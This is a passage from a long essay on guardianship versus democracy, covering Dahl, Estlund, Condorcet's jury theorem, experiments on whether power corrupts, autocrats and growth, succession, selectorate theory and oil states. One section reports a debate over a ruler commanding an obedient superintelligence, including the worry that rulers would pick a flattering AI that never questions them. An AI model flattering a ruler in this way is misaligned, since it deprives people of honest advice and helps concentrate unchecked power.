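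He also described a choice between two strategies. One makes nuclear war less likely, but if war comes, nearly everyone in the United States dies. The other makes war more likely, but only about a quarter of the population would die. If the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second, the expected loss is about a tenth of the population in both cases. Choosing between them means deciding whether a small risk of losing nearly everyone is worse than a larger risk of losing a quarter, and no expert can settle that by knowing more about missiles.

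Specialists also make practical mistakes. Critics warned that if the United States put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union would do the same and make arms control harder. The United States went ahead, and both predictions came true. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. Dahl thought specialists were prone to such errors because they know one field deeply and have to be amateurs in the others. He suggested testing anyone who claims to have mastered the whole art of government by asking for their policies in a dozen areas and having experts in each area examine the answers.

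In *Architects and Engineers*, Moore (2021) explains the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman's argument that experts on society also need to predict how people will respond to a policy. Those responses depend on what people believe, and Friedman argues that experts often do not realise how little they know about these beliefs. Friedrich Hayek's argument that knowledge is dispersed across society supports a similar conclusion.

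Guardians would need virtue as well as knowledge, and Dahl doubted that they would stay virtuous. He cited Mill's maxim that people are safe from harm by others only to the extent that they can and do protect themselves. He added that nobody had found a satisfactory way to select and train guardians, or to remove those who turned out badly.

Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, returned to guardianship at greater length. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, disputes three of his arguments: that the people are as competent as any elite in moral matters, that an elite will not act on moral truth unless the people control it, and that only the people can decide who belongs to the elite. Shaveko replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is surely true, but it doesn't identify a group that has all of them,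 or show that its members would keep them once in power. Dahl needs to show only that no particular group has earned the right to rule without ordinary people's consent, not that ordinary people are wise. His case rests partly on human limitations, however, and Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that a superintelligence might appear to have the knowledge he requires of rulers.

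### A guardianship that already exists

Democracies hand decisions to experts all the time. Dahl accepted this as long as the public sets the terms and can take its authority back, which he called delegation. If citizens know too little to set sensible terms, he thought, they have "alienated" their authority, or given it away. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy Itself* quotes his conclusion that the outward forms of democracy can then hide "a de facto regime of guardianship". He thought this had already happened with nuclear weapons, and described public control over them as "a control that in fact we have never had".

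Even elected leaders may have little real control. The officer responsible for the US president's nuclear briefcase from the Johnson to the Carter administration wrote that no president could open it, because only junior officers, aides and the head of the White House Military Office had the combination. He also said that new presidents received at most one memo about the briefcase's contents, which changed constantly.

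The power to launch nuclear weapons is still highly concentrated. According to *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (van Buuren, 2025), it generally rests with one president or prime minister, with at most a handful of other officials acting as a check. The usual justification is speed, since a country under attack might have only minutes to respond. But van Buuren points out that this applies only to retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Speed therefore explains only part of the concentration, and governments could share the power over first use more widely.

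This is only partial guardianship, as Dahl knew, because American officials answer to elected politicians to some extent and voters can replace a president. But secrecy leaves voters with little information before a nuclear war, and an election afterward would be no remedy. Schaefer (1986), reviewing Dahl's *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, noted that his main remedy was clear public information that everyone could access. That would help with questions citizens can debate in advance, such as targeting policy, but it would do little for a decision that one person has to make in ten minutes.

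### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund argues that even a group that met all of Dahl's requirements would have no right to rule merely because its members knew best. He calls the opposite view the "expert/boss fallacy". His objection in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know exactly what you should eat, but she has no right to force you to eat it. Estlund (2009) observes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that a doctor is allowed to treat you mainly because you consented, but most people have never consented to their government.

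Knowing more does not by itself give anyone the right to rule, though some further principle might connect the two. Estlund's own principle makes this difficult for experts. He holds that nobody may rule others without a justification that people with any "qualified" point of view could accept. A mistaken view can still be qualified, but some views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, are not. Even if the pope really knew God's will, for example, atheists could reasonably reject Catholic doctrine as a basis for laws that bind them. Since reasonable people also disagree about who is wise, nobody can justify ruling others by claiming to be wise.

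John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is a harder case, because almost everyone agrees that education helps people govern well. Estlund replies in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003) that it may be undeniable that a better-educated population would govern itself better, but it doesn't follow that a country would do better by giving more votes to those who happen to be educated. They might share class or racial prejudices that outweigh the benefits of their education, and a reasonable person could worry about this even if nobody can prove it.

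Estlund argues that democratic laws can bind people even when they are mistaken, if the procedure is better than chance and all qualified points of view can accept it. Fairness alone is not enough, since tossing a coin would be just as fair. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a prisoner just because he disagrees with the verdict, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict, and nobody would owe the same respect to a court that decided at random.

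Brennan replies that he never said experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people should not be. That claim requires a reason to withhold power, not a reason to grant it. This avoids the fallacy, but any exam still has to draw a line between voters, and Brennan accepts that reasonable people may object to it. He thinks letting incompetent people rule is the greater injustice.

Other critics attack the acceptability requirement. Mulligan argues that it would rule out democracy and every other plausible system, since a reasonable person can object to any of them. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that it fails to rule out some forms of expert rule. Estlund can reply that equal voting at least does not require claiming that some citizens are wiser than others. But much depends on which views count as qualified, and he deliberately leaves that open, which makes his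 own answer less convincing than the question he puts to the expert.

Estlund says that epistocracy permanently subjects some people to the rule of others, whereas majority rule does not. Landa and Pevnick (2019) doubt that representative democracy shares this advantage with direct democracy, because representatives rule too. Members of the neighbouring island's council do have more power than ordinary voters, but unlike the five engineers, they have no permanent claim to it.

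### When obeying an expert helps

The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a principle that could bridge Estlund's gap between knowing more and having authority, and it doesn't require everyone's acceptance. On his "service" view, someone has authority over you if you would act more in line with the reasons you already have by following her orders than by following your own judgment. Raz limited this to matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for yourself. For instance, you have reason not to poison your children, so if the engineers can detect contamination and you cannot, you should boil your water when they tell you to.

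In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) builds the best case he can for expert rule from this idea, but objects that obeying experts helps only if you can tell who they are. Suppose you would judge an issue correctly 60% of the time, a real expert 90% and a charlatan 20%. If you can only guess which of the two is the expert, obeying your choice will make you right 55% of the time, so you would do better to trust yourself. Obeying improves on your own judgment only if you pick the real expert more than about 57% of the time. In politics, Viehoff argues, people often find it as hard to identify the expert as to judge the issue. Even when they can identify experts, different citizens will have reason to follow different ones, so no expert has authority over everyone.

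The engineers pass this test on some matters. Islanders have drunk the water for years and would have noticed if bad advice had made them ill. But the islanders have no similar record for judging whether the engineers were right to put farms before gardens, because they disagree about what a good result would be. Even where Raz's view gives the engineers authority, it doesn't explain why nobody should be able to dismiss them. People can obey a ship's pilot during a storm and choose another for the next voyage. Viehoff also allows voters to prefer competent candidates, since choosing an expert for an office is different from owing someone obedience because she is an expert.

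### Can a crowd do better than an expert?

Estlund and Viehoff both grant that some people know better than others, but a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 suggests that a crowd can outperform its wisest member. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each citizen independently has a 60% chance of choosing the right one. If three citizens vote, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Larger groups do even better, provided each voter is right more than half the time.

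| Number voting | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 41 | 90% | 10% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of 41 citizens who are each independently right 60% of the time will be right about as often as one expert who is right 90% of the time. A majority of 101 such citizens will be right more often than the expert. But the theorem also applies to groups of experts. If five engineers were each independently right 90% of the time, a majority of them would be right 99% of the time.

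Estlund doubts that the result applies to real elections. Political choices often have more than two options, and a vote between the last two does not help if the best option has already dropped out. The electorate must also be very large if each voter is only slightly better than chance. If 1,000 people are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right only about 73% of the time, not almost always, as Estlund's illustration suggests. Most seriously, voters can do worse than chance. In a society where most people are racist, a majority may be reliably wrong about race, as in the last column of the table.

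Independence is just as important. If all 101 citizens copy one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. If only 21 of them copy it and the other 80 judge for themselves, the majority's accuracy still falls from 98% to about 71%. This is because when the newspaper is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of those 80 are right, which happens less than a third of the time. On the island, where everything people know about the plant comes from the engineers, a referendum on its capacity would mostly repeat the engineers' opinion.

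Citizens can also discuss a problem before they vote. On Estlund's reading, Aristotle saw that the wisest person would usually decide better together with several others, just as the best student in a class would do better on a test with help from the next best. Aristotle allowed for an exception if one person was so far above the rest that consulting others would only do harm. The political theorist Hélène Landemore extends the point to the whole public. As Rost summarises her view, discussion among people who think differently produces better results than individual experts do, however capable they are.

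Landemore drew partly on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. They modelled people searching for the best solution to a problem with different methods, any of which can get stuck. Under certain conditions, a large enough random group almost surely does better than an equally large group of the best individual performers. The top performers tend to use the same method and get stuck in the same places, while someone in the random group can always find the next improvement.

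The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Hong and Page assume that for every imperfect solution, somebody can find a better one, and they let the group of top performers become, in effect, many copies of one person. They also assume that everyone agrees on which solutions are better. People often disagree about that in politics, so the theorem does little to settle whether to put farms before gardens. Landemore has a more practical argument that does not depend on the theorem. If nobody knows in advance whose knowledge a future problem will require, excluding anyone is risky. This supports wide consultation, but a guardian could consult widely and still make every decision alone.

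### Mill's perfect despot

In chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. Mill argued that even if a ruler had the superhuman energy and knowledge needed to run everything well, his subjects would have no reason to think about public affairs, since their thinking would change nothing. A few might still study science, but most would care only about their private lives, and in time they would lose the ability to manage anything larger.

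Mill considered a despot who tries to prevent this by allowing free discussion. Sooner or later, the public will form an opinion he thinks is wrong. If he usually gives way, he is a constitutional monarch rather than a despot. If he overrules the public, he must either suppress the opposition or live with a lasting conflict with the people. He can't let people learn by governing themselves and also make every decision himself.

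Dahl similarly argued that democracies make mistakes, but that people who have to live with their own decisions can learn from them, and guardianship denies most people that chance. This is plausible, though neither Mill nor Dahl proved it. Estlund asks why people without votes would not take an interest in politics anyway if public discussion influenced their rulers, and some surely would. Mill was also inconsistent, because he defended British rule in India on the ground that its people were not ready to govern themselves, and any guardian could say the same of his subjects.

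Part of Mill's argument nevertheless applies to the island, whatever its people are like. An islander has little reason to spend years studying desalination if the engineers already have their successors in mind and nobody is allowed to question the engineers' figures. Thirty years after the plant opened, the engineers may be right that nobody else could run it, but that would not be so if a second team had been given the manuals.

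## Do well-meaning rulers stay well-meaning and govern well?

Mill gave his imaginary despot superhuman knowledge and lasting good intentions. A real ruler may lack that knowledge or lose those intentions. Whether this happens is an empirical question, separate from the moral one, since even a ruler who stays kind leaves his subjects at his mercy. But most people who admire benevolent dictators predict that a good person with unchecked power will achieve more than a quarrelling parliament would. Experiments on power and the economic record of autocrats both provide evidence about that prediction.

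### Does power corrupt?

The historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Watching politicians is a poor way to test this, because people who are already corrupt may be keener to get power. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated task. Half could raise or cut workers' pay and transfer them, while the rest could only use persuasion. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the supervisors with these powers relied on persuasion in 16% of their 198 attempts to influence workers. They also rated their workers lower than the other supervisors did, and 35% wanted to meet a worker over coffee, compared with 79% of the others.

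The first result is weak evidence of corruption, because a manager who offers a raise is using an ordinary tool that the other group didn't have. The low ratings and the coldness are more worrying, but each group had only about 14 people, so the coffee result compares roughly 5 people with 11.

MacLellan searched for a published replication of Kipnis's study and asked specialists in the field, but found none. His own attempt, for an undergraduate thesis, was a pilot with seven students. He reported that supervisors almost never used their powers, but he counted only threats of punishment. Every supervisor who could offer a raise did so. The pilot therefore neither confirms nor refutes Kipnis's findings.

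Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, ran a larger test with real money, using dictator games, in which one player divides the money and the others have to accept the result. Their first experiment had 478 students, 162 of whom were randomly chosen as leaders. A leader could leave everyone's pay alone, give up a little to help the followers, or gain 50 points while the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option, in which the leader gained 150 points and the followers lost 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose one of the selfish options.

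| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Temptation may explain part of the increase, since the fourth option tripled what a leader could gain. Bendahan and colleagues also acknowledge that a leader with three followers took only 20 points from each, which may have felt less harmful than taking 60 from one person.

Their second experiment had 240 students, of whom 168 served as leaders. Beforehand, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader would do, and announced the answers. Only about 3% chose the selfish option. The leaders then made 15 decisions each. After the fifth, 72 of them gained two more followers, and after the tenth they could also choose the very selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47% of those whose power stayed low made no selfish choices in the last ten decisions,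 compared with only 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty behaved better at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them as their power grew. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone.

Even so, about one in five of the leaders who gained power kept to the standard they had set. Other studies suggest that power affects people differently. MacLellan describes a 2001 experiment in which people divided work between themselves and absent partners. Those who saw relationships as exchanges gave their partners more of the work, and those who felt responsible for others took more themselves. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* reports a review by the psychologist Melissa Williams, who found that personality, individualism, values and desire for power influence whether a leader behaves ethically.

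None of these experiments studied actual rulers. Bendahan's first experiment took about 15 minutes and paid leaders between $12 and $21. Their followers were anonymous and could not flatter, resist or overthrow them. In other studies, subjects only remember or imagine having power, which may not have the same effect. Mead (2018) notes that recalling a time of power raised people's self-esteem, but that actual power over a group task did not. Foulk, in *Being the boss is not always good*, describes a field experiment with 108 working managers over ten workdays and concludes that power worsens how they treat others. Managers, however, still answer to bosses and personnel departments. Years of real rule could corrupt people more than a game does, because flatterers and enemies surround a ruler, or less, because a ruler has a reputation and knows some of his subjects. The experiments support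 the modest conclusion that people with more discretion over others' money tend to take more of it, including many who had said they shouldn't.

### Are autocrats good for growth?

A ruler could become vain and greedy and still run the economy well. Economic growth is an incomplete measure of good government, but economists have long records of it, and admirers of benevolent autocrats usually point to it.

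A ruler's effect on economic growth is hard to measure because rulers often fall when the economy does badly. In 2005, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken therefore studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of these deaths is unlikely to depend on the economy. Growth changed more after the deaths than would be expected if leaders made no difference, and the effect came from autocrats rather than democratic leaders. This suggests that it matters who the autocrat is, but the method cannot show whether autocrats tend to help or harm growth.

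Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, used data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 and attributed all growth during each autocrat's rule to him. They then counted the autocrats whose growth was far enough above or below average to pass a standard statistical test. If growth varied between rulers only by luck, about 2.5% would pass for high growth and about 2.5% for low growth.

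Among 661 autocrats, luck alone would produce about 17 apparent successes and 17 apparent failures. Rizio and Skali found about 22 successes (3.3%) and 45 failures (6.8%). Chance could explain the number of successes, but the number of failures was far above the range expected by chance. The 189 autocrats who ruled for more than ten years were no more likely to succeed, with about 4 successes and 11 failures. Growth under the successful autocrats was no faster than in the years before they took power, whereas growth fell when the failures took over.

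Some autocrats may still have helped. Growth varies so much from year to year that a ruler could do some good without passing the test, and among the most autocratic regimes there was weak evidence of more successes than luck would produce. The data also don't record rulers' intentions. Some autocrats promote growth because they own much of the economy, or because a party or elite would remove them if they failed. Rizio and Skali cite a theoretical model by Besley and Kudamatsu in which autocrats govern well when such a group is secure enough to dismiss them. Good government by an autocrat who can be dismissed is weak evidence in favor of unchecked power.

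The economist William Easterly has argued that people give benevolent autocrats too much credit because they reason badly about probability. Rizio and Skali's data illustrate one such mistake. Of the 253 leaders in the top fifth for growth, 114 were autocrats, or 45%, so someone who studies only economic miracles will often come across autocrats. But those 114 were only 18% of all the autocrats, and 27% of autocrats were in the bottom fifth. The share of autocrats who succeed is the more useful figure for deciding whether to trust one. People also tend to credit leaders for results they did not control. In later work with Steven Pennings, Easterly concluded that leaders in general hardly matter for growth. Rizio and Skali disagree, as do Jones and Olken. But successful autocrats deserve little credit if leaders hardly matter, and the autocrats who do matter usually do harm if Rizio and Skali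 are right.

Other economists compare whole systems of government. Democracies are richer on average, but they may have been richer before they became democratic. To account for this, Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson compared each country with its own past in a 2019 paper. They controlled for events that affected every country in a given year, and for income in the previous four years, because countries often change their system of government during a slump. They found that democracy increases growth.

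Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, repeated the analysis with eight ways of classifying countries. By Acemoglu and colleagues' own classification, turning autocratic lowered income per person by about 0.8% in the first year. Five of the eight classifications produced a clear loss, and three produced little or none. Blattman and colleagues then separated personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power, from those where a party, legislature or military organisation limits the ruler. Between 1961 and 2010, average yearly growth was 2.4% in democracies, 2.3% in autocracies with such institutions and 1.4% in personalist ones. Growing one percentage point faster each year makes a country 64% richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been. When they added the controls, any loss from autocracy was again concentrated in personalist regimes.

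This counts against the claim that only democracies prosper, but it counts more against the case for a benevolent dictator, whose power is supposed to be unchecked. As with all comparisons between countries, an unmeasured factor may explain both the type of regime and the growth.

### Singapore

Singapore is the best counterexample to the claim that rulers whom voters can't easily remove always govern badly. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister from 1959 to 1990, and under him a poor port became a rich and orderly city with a reputation for honest government. His People's Action Party has governed ever since, under three more prime ministers, and the country has continued to prosper. Luck alone is not a satisfying explanation for such a long run.

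But Lee did not rule alone. Blattman and colleagues cite Singapore under his party as an autocracy with institutions, unlike personalist dictatorships such as Mobutu's in Zaire. Lee led a disciplined party and had to win elections, though the opposition faced heavy disadvantages. Singapore is therefore good evidence that a capable party can govern well without full democracy, but much weaker evidence that one person can be trusted with unlimited power.

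Lee is also easier to admire in hindsight than he would have been to pick in advance. A country that gives up the power to dismiss its ruler does so before it knows how he will govern. Singapore became independent in 1965, the year Mobutu seized power in the Congo. By the time Mobutu fell in 1997, income per person there had dropped by at least half and he had amassed a fortune of around $5 billion.

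### Who tells the ruler the truth?

A kind ruler needs accurate information to do any good. In 1998 the political economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that the more a ruler can punish people, the less willing they are to tell him anything unwelcome, so he can't tell real support from pretence. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. Like Pettit's worker who keeps quiet about politics, officials may censor themselves even if the ruler has never punished anyone for honesty.

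Suppose half of a ruler's projects fail, and officials report 80% of the failures as successes. Out of 100 projects, he hears of 90 successes, but only 50 are real. A report of success is then right 56% of the time, little better than a coin toss. If officials hid only 10% of the failures, it would be right 91% of the time, even if the ruler were no more intelligent or well-meaning.

In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan, a region of the Soviet Union, promised to triple its meat production in a year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to hear this because he hoped to overtake the United States. The region met its target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding animals, and by buying meat elsewhere. Farming there collapsed the following year. Khrushchev did not want to ruin Ryazan's farms, and ambition may have distorted the reports as much as fear did. On a far larger scale, Mao Zedong's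 Great Leap Forward contributed to a famine while local officials reported enormous harvests.

A ruler can get better information by running secret polls, allowing some local protest or keeping several agencies that check one another. Newspapers and opposition parties would work better, because they gain from exposing failure, but they also make it easier to replace him. Because he wants to stay in power, he may also prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones, which makes his information worse. Elected leaders hear plenty of flattery too, but they can't easily stop their opponents from publishing bad news.

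### What happens when the good ruler dies?

Suppose a country chooses autocrats well enough that each has an 80% chance of being good. If the chances are independent, the probability that five in a row are good is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Autocrats in Rizio and Skali's data ruled for nine years on average, so five of them would cover about 45 years. For an 80% chance of five good rulers in a row, each would need about a 96% chance of being good.

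The chances may not be independent, since a good ruler will probably choose a successor carefully. Suppose the first ruler again has an 80% chance of being good, and good rulers choose good successors 95% of the time, while bad rulers do so only 20% of the time. The chance of five good rulers in a row rises to about 65%. But once a bad ruler takes over, the country will have five bad rulers in a row on average, because each of them also chooses the next, compared with slightly more than one if the chances were independent.

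The five engineers on the island can train their successors carefully, and the arrangement may work for decades, but the first bad group will have the same right to choose the next. Voters on the neighbouring island may be no better at choosing, and their council may appoint a fool, but they have less need to be right every time because they can dismiss him. Some autocracies handle succession well, as Singapore has, but they rely on parties and rules that outlast the ruler, which means he has accepted some limits on his power.

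### Would secure power make people kinder?

All this evidence comes from rulers who were mortal, badly informed and often afraid. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence might be none of these. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it debate what such a ruler would do. They exchanged drafts privately for about ten rounds over a month, each strengthening his case against the other's, and still disagreed when they published.

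Herd argues that most people wish others more good than harm, and behave worse when they feel threatened. Past rulers had to fight for power, and many risked torture or death if they lost it. They also had to take wealth from their subjects to be rich themselves. A ruler whose AI provided complete safety, endless wealth and honest advice would have none of these reasons to be cruel, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd also thinks people's characters change with their circumstances, so that over decades or centuries "secure power probably purifies". He makes an exception for sadists and people without empathy, and puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10% under the people most likely to gain control. He would prefer that nobody build such an AI until people understand it better.

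cousin_it takes history as evidence of the opposite, since subjects have usually fared worse under rulers who were more powerful and less accountable. The same king, Leopold II, treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. A ruler who no longer needed people's labour might neglect them, or replace them with creatures he liked better. A well-meaning ruler might impose his religion or ideology on everyone. Herd expects the AI to correct such mistakes, but cousin_it replies that rulers want yes-men and would choose an AI that never questioned them. Its flattery could make them see other people as less and less real.

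The experiments bear on this only indirectly. The leaders in Bendahan's games were completely secure, because their followers were anonymous and couldn't retaliate, yet greater power still made them more selfish. This counts against the idea that security is enough to keep a ruler well-meaning. But those leaders stood to gain money, and Herd's ruler would already have everything money can buy. University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018) gives Herd some support. In three studies of people working in Polish and American organisations, those with more power over others tended to be more aggressive and exploitative, while those with a greater sense of personal control tended to be less so. But these are only correlations, and Herd's ruler would have a great deal of both power over others and personal control.

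Leopold is a useful comparison because his character was the same in both countries, but his power was not the only thing that differed between them. He also wanted the Congo's wealth, and cousin_it concedes that a ruler with advanced AI would not face that economic pressure. Ryazan supports Herd's argument in one way, because it shows how much harm ignorance can do without malice. An honest AI could have warned Khrushchev about the cows, but it could not have made him want to listen.

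Herd's claim that people improve when they are safe and comfortable is the weakest part of his case. One reader of the debate pointed out that people often grow through difficulties they would never have chosen, and imagined a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and never faces a challenge unless he requests one. Another observed that many people who are physically safe today still worry about what others think of them. Herd accepted that a ruler might still crave admiration, but thought making people happy would be the easiest way to get it.

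History offers no example of how a ruler who needed nobody would behave, because all past rulers depended on other people. They needed soldiers, tax collectors and farmers, and they had rivals who might win those people over. Herd can blame rulers' cruelty on that dependence, since it gave them reasons to fear and exploit their subjects. But it also gave them reasons for restraint, because a king who starved his farmers lost tax revenue and one who betrayed his soldiers could lose his throne. A ruler who needed nobody would be free of both kinds of pressure.

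## How can a technology free rulers from depending on the people they rule?

A ruler depends on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who have power over him because they can desert, stall, strike or back a rival. The island's engineers are in a stronger position than most kings because their plant needs only five people. If it burned coal that 300 islanders shovelled by hand, the shovellers could stop the water by going home, so the engineers would have to bargain with them. If a machine replaced the shovellers, the engineers would no longer need to bargain, even though they had gained no new legal power.

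### When technology helped the many

Tucker (2024), a former Bank of England official, argues in *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power* that for about three centuries new technology and political freedom mostly strengthened each other. He thinks this was because new technology usually made more people capable of meaningful resistance, meaning resistance that reduces what a ruling group gains from ruling.

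His earliest example comes from Aristotle, who noticed that more people had political influence in Greek cities once hoplites, infantry with large shields, fought alongside the cavalry. Firearms later had a similar effect. Other inventions produced a merchant class that could press for rights protecting its trade. In the factory age, a single worker could hardly bargain with an employer, but workers who acted together could win group rights, which they used to press for the vote. In the twentieth century, millions of people moved into office jobs and became the core of civil society.

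This pattern comes from a few examples, and others don't fit it. The rulers in Mumford's history needed thousands of labourers to build their monuments, yet the labourers had almost no say. Workers whom a ruler needs have power only if they can stop work together and survive the punishment. A technology can therefore weaken them by doing their work or by making it harder for them to act together. Tucker fears that surveillance has begun to make acting together harder.

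### How many supporters does a ruler need?

Rulers depend on some people more than others. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) explains government policy by the number of people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. These people are called the winning coalition, and the larger group who have some chance of joining it is called the selectorate. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but he needed the support of only his Republican Guard and his own clan. The theory also offers an explanation for Leopold II's cruelty in the Congo, where his winning coalition was a small armed force that helped him strip the country of its wealth.

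Suppose a ruler has 100 units to spend. He can divide them among the members of his coalition, or buy a public good, such as clean air, that is worth 1 unit to each person in the country.

| Size of coalition | Each member's share of the 100 units | Each member's gain from the public good | What members prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | Private rewards |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | No preference |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | The public good |

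In a country of a million people, a public good worth 1 unit to each person is worth a million units in total. A ruler who depends on a coalition of ten will still divide the 100 units among them, because those ten people decide whether he stays in power. If he buys the public good out of kindness, each supporter gets only 1 unit, and a rival can win them over by offering up to 10. The theory therefore implies that autocrats who concentrate on the public's welfare tend to lose power sooner than those who concentrate on bribes.

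Now suppose the ruler depends on 1,000 guards and clerks. Private rewards would give each of them 0.1 units, so he buys the public good. Then machines take over 950 of the jobs. Private rewards would now give each of the remaining 50 people 2 units, so he chooses those instead. The public good is worth as much to the country as before, and the ruler's character is the same.

Rulers also need taxpayers, which can protect the public even when the coalition is small. Suppose the public good is a school system that makes people more productive and brings in an extra 75 units of tax. Each of the ruler's 50 supporters would get 1.5 units of that tax, plus 1 unit of benefit from the schools. This total of 2.5 units is more than the 2 they would get from private rewards, so the ruler builds the schools. If machines produce the revenue instead, the schools bring in no extra tax, and the ruler no longer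 has a reason to build them.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, include both kinds of dependence in a government's budget. In slightly simplified notation, it is

R + tN·f(g) ≥ pg + Wz

The left side is revenue. N people pay tax at rate t on their output, f(g), which rises with the amount of public goods, g. R is "free" revenue that needs little work from citizens, such as oil money or foreign aid. The right side is spending, where p is the price of public goods, W is the size of the coalition and z is the private reward for each member. A technology that replaces workers raises R, and one that replaces supporters lowers W. In the model, some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make citizens more productive but also endanger the ruler by making a revolt more likely to succeed.

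A smaller coalition also makes its members more loyal. If a ruler needs ten supporters and can choose them from 1,000 eligible people, someone who helps a rival take over has only a 1% chance of a lasting place in the rival's coalition. But this holds only if supporters are easy to replace. If only five people can run the machines, the ruler depends heavily on each of them. Automation may then move power from thousands of guards to a handful of technicians without giving the public any more of it.

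The theory is simpler than real politics, and coalition size is hard to measure. The index that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use gives a country points for features such as a non-military government and competitive parties. It does not count supporters, so machines could replace half a country's police without changing its score. In 2008 the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticised some of the statistical tests behind the theory. The theory's creators accepted part of the criticism in a reply summarised on ScienceGate, but maintained that coalition size predicts how far governments provide public goods.

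### Oil as a substitute for taxpayers

Oil brings governments a lot of money but employs few people, so oil-rich countries offer a real-world test of what happens when governments need their citizens less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to estimate that a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points on a 10-point democracy scale because of its oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the idea that democracy is weaker where governments depend less on their citizens, since farming employs more people and brings less money directly to the state.

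Ross considered several reasons for the effect. Oil money may let governments keep taxes low, so that people demand less in return, and buy off opponents. It may pay for more police and soldiers, or make a country richer without the social changes that usually encourage democracy. He found some evidence for the tax explanation, since countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and accounting for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But he cited the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

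Oil states may differ from other states in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Ross reported in a footnote that when he compared each country only with its own past, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the oil effect mainly on this ground. They compared countries with their own pasts, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no evidence that oil prevents democracy.

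In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the late 1970s. For most of that period, there was little oil income to study. Nobody produced oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth per person. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The timing matters because the theory is about money that reaches the ruler, and oil seems to have become a political problem when governments began to collect that money.

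Lall used a different method for handling missing data and sided with Andersen and Ross, but O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, say that scholars still disagree about whether oil harms politics in general, but that there is substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule.

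If oil money helps rulers to ignore their subjects, losing it should make them more responsive. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. Some might have become so anyway, but after 15 years the countries' democracy scores were about 9 percentage points higher relative to the general trend among them. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy grew and elections became more competitive. The peaks came in different years, so a single outside event is less likely to explain the pattern, though something else could have changed in each country at the same time.

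### Weapons without armies

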